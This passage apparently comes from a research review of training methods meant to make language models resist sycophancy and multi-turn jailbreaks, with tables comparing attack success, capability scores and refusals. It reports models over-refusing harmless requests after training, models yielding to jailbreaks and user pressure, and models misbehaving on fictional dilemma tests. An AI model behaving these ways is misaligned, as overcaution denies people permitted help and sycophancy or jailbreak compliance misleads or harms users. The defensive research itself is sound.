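| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
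| Answers harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training reduced sycophancy more in models that were more sycophantic to begin with. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training and about 80% after either version of it, and its MMLU score rose slightly.

Output training nearly eliminated these jailbreaks but made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Those requests were all chosen because they look harmful, so refusals would rise less in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't try it.

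The sycophancy results are weak evidence about adaptation because the user always suggests a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score. The MMLU questions contain no suggestions, so they don't test adaptation to suggestions either. Irpan and colleagues recognise that their models might learn to ignore too much, as the models trained only to resist persuasion did in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. Consistency training also uses the model's own original answer as its target, so when that answer is wrong, training could teach the model to keep the mistake.

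The adaptation half of the separability test would measure whether the model still accepted valid corrections after training. If it did, it would have learned to ignore unsupported preferences rather than users in general.

The clean prompt is less obvious for a long conversation. A developer can remove a user's stated preference from an arithmetic question without changing the question, but removing forty turns would also remove valid corrections, and training on such pairs would teach the model to ignore corrections. The developer would need pairs that keep every correction and differ only in irrelevant pressure. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of a conversation are irrelevant, the same judgement that is difficult for models.

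### Training on whole conversations

Developers can also train a model on attacks that last several turns. Chen and colleagues compared their safe example with two such methods, MTSA and MUSE. MTSA uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people would prefer, and MUSE uses direct preference optimisation. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

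| | Original | MTSA | MUSE | Safe example last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, average | 76.7% | 33.3% | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| Long documents (LongBench v2) | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| Refuses harmless requests (XSTest) | 9.0% | – | 28.0% | 9.2% |

Both kinds of training more than halved the success rate of attacks, but they also made the models somewhat less capable, and MUSE tripled refusals of harmless requests. The loss on long documents is especially relevant because it suggests that a model may become worse at using its context in general. However, Chen and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, and more careful training might have produced better results. They didn't measure whether the trained models accepted corrections or learned from demonstrations.

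This loss of adaptation may come from what the training rewards rather than from multi-turn training itself. If a reward penalises only harmful replies, a model can avoid the penalty by becoming less responsive to the whole conversation. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their puzzles by also rewarding correct updates. A similar reward for ordinary chats would need conversations with known right answers, including some in which the user is right and the model is wrong.

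Even a well-chosen reward may change a model's behaviour only in some conversations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that learns to resist pressure in ten-turn conversations about chemistry might still give in on turn 50 of a conversation about a user's marriage. Side effects could be just as uneven. If training made a model stubborn only in emotional conversations, testing whether it accepts corrections in arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

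Training on reasons may generalise better than training on cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Lowet and Kurzeja adapted this approach for their documents, which may be why their adapters helped against jailbreaks that looked nothing like the training data. But the adapters also increased refusals of harmless requests, so training that generalises more broadly can spread unwanted effects too.
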